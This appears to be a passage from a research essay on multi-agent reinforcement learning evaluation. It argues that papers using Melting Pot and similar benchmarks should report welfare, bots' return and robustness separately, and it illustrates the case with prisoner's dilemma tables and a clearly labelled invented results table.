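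Prosocial training sometimes made agents less robust. In Stag Hunt, two players do best if they both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag alone would do better hunting hare. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players gain only if they choose the same option, and each prefers a different one. Prosocial OPRE and prosocial ACB earned about as much in training for these two games as their selfish counterparts, but in the tests they scored closer to the random agent. Leibo and colleagues attribute these test scores to the agents having learned only to cooperate, which left them vulnerable to defectors.

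The 2021 results show that a population can be good for others and do well in training, yet still fail among strangers. No one could have predicted that failure from the training return or the bots' return. But the results do not establish that prosocial training makes agents exploitable in general. In the second version of Melting Pot, which had new scenarios and retuned algorithms, Agapiou and colleagues found that prosocial agents did best in Stag Hunt and in the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest.

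### What each measure rewards

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma allows an exact comparison of the measures. The bots are again an unconditional cooperator, a retaliator that never forgives, and an unconditional defector. The first five rows give means over the three scenarios. Nash welfare is the square root of the product of the two players' returns.

| Measure | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Always defect |
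|---|---|---|---|
| Focal return | 20 | 23 | 24.7 |
| Background return | 36.7 | 24.7 | 6.3 |
| Total return | 56.7 | 47.7 | 31 |
| Nash welfare | 20 | 23.7 | 7.1 |
| Worst-off welfare | 20 | 23 | 6.3 |
| Lowest focal return in any scenario | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Return with a copy of itself | 30 | 30 | 10 |

Always cooperating has the highest background return because of one scenario, in which the defecting bot earns 50 points against it but only 14 against tit for tat. The other two bots earn 30 against either strategy. An evaluator who ranked agents by background return alone would therefore reward them for being exploited. Total return has the same fault here, because a defector and its victim together earn 5 points per round, while two defectors earn only 2.

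Ranking strategies by their lowest focal return has the opposite fault. All three strategies get their lowest return in the scenario with the defector, so this ranking puts constant defection first, by one point, and does not reflect how the strategies treat other partners. If the evaluator uses the lowest normalized score instead, all three strategies get 0, because each comes last in at least one scenario.

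Nash and worst-off welfare both rank tit for tat first, but either one alone would hide which player did badly, because both treat the two players alike. Always cooperating gets 0 on both measures in the scenario with the defecting bot because the focal agent ends up with nothing, and always defecting gets 0 in the scenario with the cooperating bot because the bot ends up with nothing. A reader who saw only the zeros could not tell whether a population was exploited or exploited others, and would want to know that before deciding how to fix it or whether to use it.

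A weighted average of background return and lowest focal return would also rank tit for tat first, provided the weight on background return is between about 5% and 43%. With equal weights, the obvious choice, always cooperating wins by 18.3 to 16.8, even though any co-player can exploit it. A combined score would therefore depend on a weight that somebody has to choose.

### Do the measures need separate columns?

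The argument for separate reporting holds only if welfare and robustness diverge often enough to matter, the focal average hides the difference, readers disagree about how much each is worth, and the extra figures are easy enough to produce.

There is good evidence that welfare and robustness can diverge, and some evidence that the conflict between them is hard to remove through training. *Learning to Contest* (2026) tested three published methods that train groups of agents to share fairly, giving them the same practice with up to two defectors that the researchers' own method received. It then measured each group's efficiency without defectors and its exploitability by whichever of two opponents did more damage, one trained to exploit the group or one programmed to claim everything every time. The extra practice did not make the fair-sharing methods both efficient and robust. Except at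 low values of one setting of the game, no method combined near-full efficiency with low exploitability, and the researchers' own method also became less robust to a defector that never backed down.

*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) measures the trade-off between welfare and robustness in small games. It examines how much welfare players can reach if nobody may gain more than $\epsilon$ by breaking the arrangement. In one experiment, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.1 let welfare rise from 0.4 to 1.0. Plotting the best welfare for each $\epsilon$ gives a frontier, which shows an evaluator whether a method is near the best trade-off or could improve welfare or robustness without sacrificing the other. Nobody can compute such a frontier for Clean Up, but an evaluator can easily plot the tested populations on the same two axes.

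Whether the focal average hides the difference depends on what else a paper reports. Scores for each scenario show a good deal about robustness, such as entry A's loss of half its return among retaliators. But because these scores cover only focal returns, they don't show what happened to the bots, which went unnoticed in the contest until the organizers looked.

The manufacturer in Leibo and colleagues' example wants its self-driving cars to make progress in any traffic, other drivers care how the cars affect them, and a regulator cares about both, so no single set of weights will suit all three. A researcher who only wants to know which of two algorithms performs better with unfamiliar co-players may reasonably rely on the focal return alone.

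The bots' returns, the total, the equality measure and the lowest score all come from episodes that the evaluator has to run anyway. The universalization test takes some additional episodes. Measuring how much a trained opponent can exploit a population takes far more compute, since the evaluator has to train a new opponent against every population. At a billion steps per substrate, this would take about as much compute as training another baseline for each population under test.

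### Benchmarks that already publish both

Welfare Diplomacy (2023) is an early benchmark that measures welfare and robustness separately. Mukobi and colleagues first had seven copies of a language-model agent play together for ten game years and reported the seventh root of their Nash welfare. They took the upper bound from a hand-written policy that settles the map peacefully and then disarms everyone. GPT-4 scored highest. It and Claude 2.0 did better than random moves, but many of the other models did not, which seems hard to reconcile with the statement in the paper's introduction that most agents attained high welfare.

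They then replaced one or two of the players with attackers. An attacker behaves like the GPT-4 agent until the others have ten or fewer military units between them, or three years have passed. It then switches to a policy trained on ordinary Diplomacy and seizes territory. Once it has more than ten supply centers, or two years remain, it disarms and collects points. With $u_i$ as player $i$'s points per year, the exploitability is

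$$E = \max_{C}\,\min_{i \in C}\left[u_i(\text{attack by } C) - u_i(\text{no attack})\right]$$

where $C$ runs over a selection of groups of one or two players. One attacker was enough to profit. The agents kept disarming beside an obviously aggressive neighbor and went on crediting it with peaceful motives. Stronger attackers might have gained more, so the measured values are closer to a minimum than to the true exploitability.

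The same pair of measures works well in the ten-round game. Against a group that always cooperates, an attacker can raise its return from 30 to 50, a gain of 20. Against tit for tat it can gain only 2, by defecting in the last round, and against constant defection it can gain nothing. Tit for tat has the same welfare among copies as unconditional cooperation, 30, but is far less exploitable. Constant defection is slightly safer than tit for tat, but its welfare is only 10. One drawback is that $E$ measures what the attacker gains, which can be less than the victim loses. For example, an attacker that gains 20 against an unconditional cooperator lowers the cooperator's return by 30.

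More recent work replaces the single attacker with a growing number of selfish players. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models write strategies as computer programs. Half of the prompts asked for strategies that put the group first, and half asked for selfish ones. The researchers mixed the two kinds in every proportion, in groups of 4 to 256, and rescaled the total return relative to the lowest and highest possible in each game. This gives a curve of welfare against the share of selfish players.

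The curves differed by game. In the game where players could contribute to a shared fund, groups using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite maintained good welfare even if all the strategies were selfish, while for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, welfare collapsed when the share of group-minded strategies fell to around 40%. In the game where players harvested a shared resource, Gemini did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 it reached only half of the possible welfare even with no selfish strategies.

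A flat curve shows that the group survives selfish members, but not how earnings are divided within it. The group-minded players may be supporting everyone else and earning less themselves. Willis and colleagues address this by simulating users who copy the assistants that earn more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare in the three games ended at 4%, 23% and 15% of its range, compared with 65%, 57% and 91% in groups of four.

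*CoopEval* offers a convenient layout for a results table, with one column for the average over all models and one for each model, so readers can see both how well the group did and which models benefited. Its scale runs from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. In games where players could sign contracts to pay each other, the average was 0.80. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could be overly nice to defectors, scored 0.56. A second row gives the scores after a simulation in which successful models spread. In one game with contracts, the model that initially ranked second fell to second to last after the simulation, because the players it had done well against had become less common.

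Other researchers add measures of behavior. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite with several of Melting Pot's games, counts the river tiles that agents clean in Clean Up and the apples they leave uneaten in Commons Harvest, on the grounds that return alone cannot capture what agents do. These counts help explain a result, but they are poor substitutes for welfare, because an agent that cleans the river among altruistic bots raises its count without helping anyone.

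### Objections and replies

A short fixed list of measures, with the focal return first, would give authors less freedom than they have now to lead with whichever measure makes their method look best. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) found that most mixed-motive studies add social measures of their own, from how often agents give gifts to how far apart they stand. A single number would still be easier to compare than five, and it would protect readers from that kind of selection.

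A contest does need a ranking. Trivedi and colleagues defined welfare as total return for simplicity, without taking a position on the alternatives, and later came to support scoring entries on several welfare measures. An organizer could do this without adding the measures up. For example, it could require that the bots earn at least as much as in some reference case, then rank the remaining entries by focal return. In the ten-round game, the reference could be what each kind of bot earns with a copy of itself, which is 30, 30 or 10, an average of 23.3. Constant defection leaves the bots with 6.3, so it is disqualified. Tit for tat leaves them with 24.7 and always cooperating leaves them with 36.7, so both qualify, and tit for tat ranks first because its focal return is higher. Contestants would tune their agents to just meet the requirement, so the held-out scenarios would matter as much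 as before.

Welfare is uninformative in zero-sum games. The total is always zero, and it follows that

$$\bar{R}_{\text{bots}} = -\frac{m}{N-m}\,\bar{R},$$

so the bots' return only repeats the focal return with the sign reversed. The sensible response is to leave those cells empty. A measure that works in most of the suite is still worth having there, and the lowest score remains useful in King of the Hill.

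Background returns also need their own reference points, because the exploiter's return doesn't show how much the bots could earn. Leibo and colleagues rescaled the bots' returns between the worst and best results, as they had done for the focal returns, which has all the same problems with weak reference agents. Filling the focal places with more bots of the same kind gives a reference that requires no training. It also shows whether the bots would have been better off among themselves, which readers will probably want to know. Compared with this reference, always cooperating in the ten-round game raises the bots' average return by 13.3 and tit for tat raises it by 1.3, while constant defection lowers it by 17. Broken down by scenario, the whole gain from always cooperating goes to the defector, which earns 40 points more than it would with its own kind. The reference is less helpful for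 Clean Up's altruists, which rarely eat even when nobody else does.

A more philosophical objection is that adding up rewards assumes a unit of reward is worth the same to every player. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player earns 2 for a berry of its favorite color and 1 for any other. The designers chose those numbers, and nothing in the game makes one player's 2 equal to another's. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the focal return, which averages over players with different tastes. Nash welfare partly avoids the problem. If the designers doubled all of one player's rewards and its disagreement point, the product would double for every population, so the populations' ranking in that scenario would stay the same. Their ranking by total return, worst-off welfare or the Gini coefficient could change. Smith and colleagues designed their protocol to count cooperating players, partly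 to avoid comparing rewards between players, but this requires deciding in advance what cooperation is.

Finally, the bots may be poor stand-ins for people. Leibo and colleagues suggest that effects on the bots may indicate how trained agents would affect humans. But the bots never learn, and some of them never defend themselves, eat or claim a wall. People who lost their territory would change their behavior or stop playing. For now, it is safer to label the column "bots' return" and claim nothing more. Researchers who mainly want to know the effect on people can put people in the background places. That is feasible at least in Clean Up, which *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) used for an experiment with human players as well as for training agents.

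### A results table for a Melting Pot paper

The table below compares a baseline with a new method, using invented figures. Every return is a mean per player. "Bots alone" is the bots' return when more bots of the same kind fill the focal places, and "all copies" is the return in the universalization test. The ranges are standard errors over training runs.

| Substrate | Population | Focal score | Lowest scenario score | Bots' return | Bots alone | All copies |
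|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Baseline | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.02 | 22 ± 3 | 35 | 3 |
| Clean Up | New method | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.31 | 48 ± 4 | 35 | 110 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Baseline | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.12 | 18 ± 2 | 27 | 14 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | New method | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.40 | 26 ± 2 | 27 | 31 |
| King of the Hill | Baseline | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.08 | – | – | – |
| King of the Hill | New method | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.11 | – | – | – |

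On focal score alone, the baseline is slightly ahead in all three games, but its lead exceeds the standard errors only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Clean Up, the baseline's agents lower the bots' return by 13 points compared with the bots playing alone, and they earn almost nothing when playing with copies of themselves. The new method's agents raise the bots' return by 13 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new method barely changes the bots' return and avoids the baseline's worst result.

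The other measures can go in a data file with one line per player per episode, giving the scenario, the player's return, and whether the player was focal. Readers can use it to calculate total, Nash or worst-off welfare and the equality of the bots' returns, or to try a different rule for averaging the scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues released standard evaluation scripts with Melting Pot 2.0 to encourage this kind of reanalysis.
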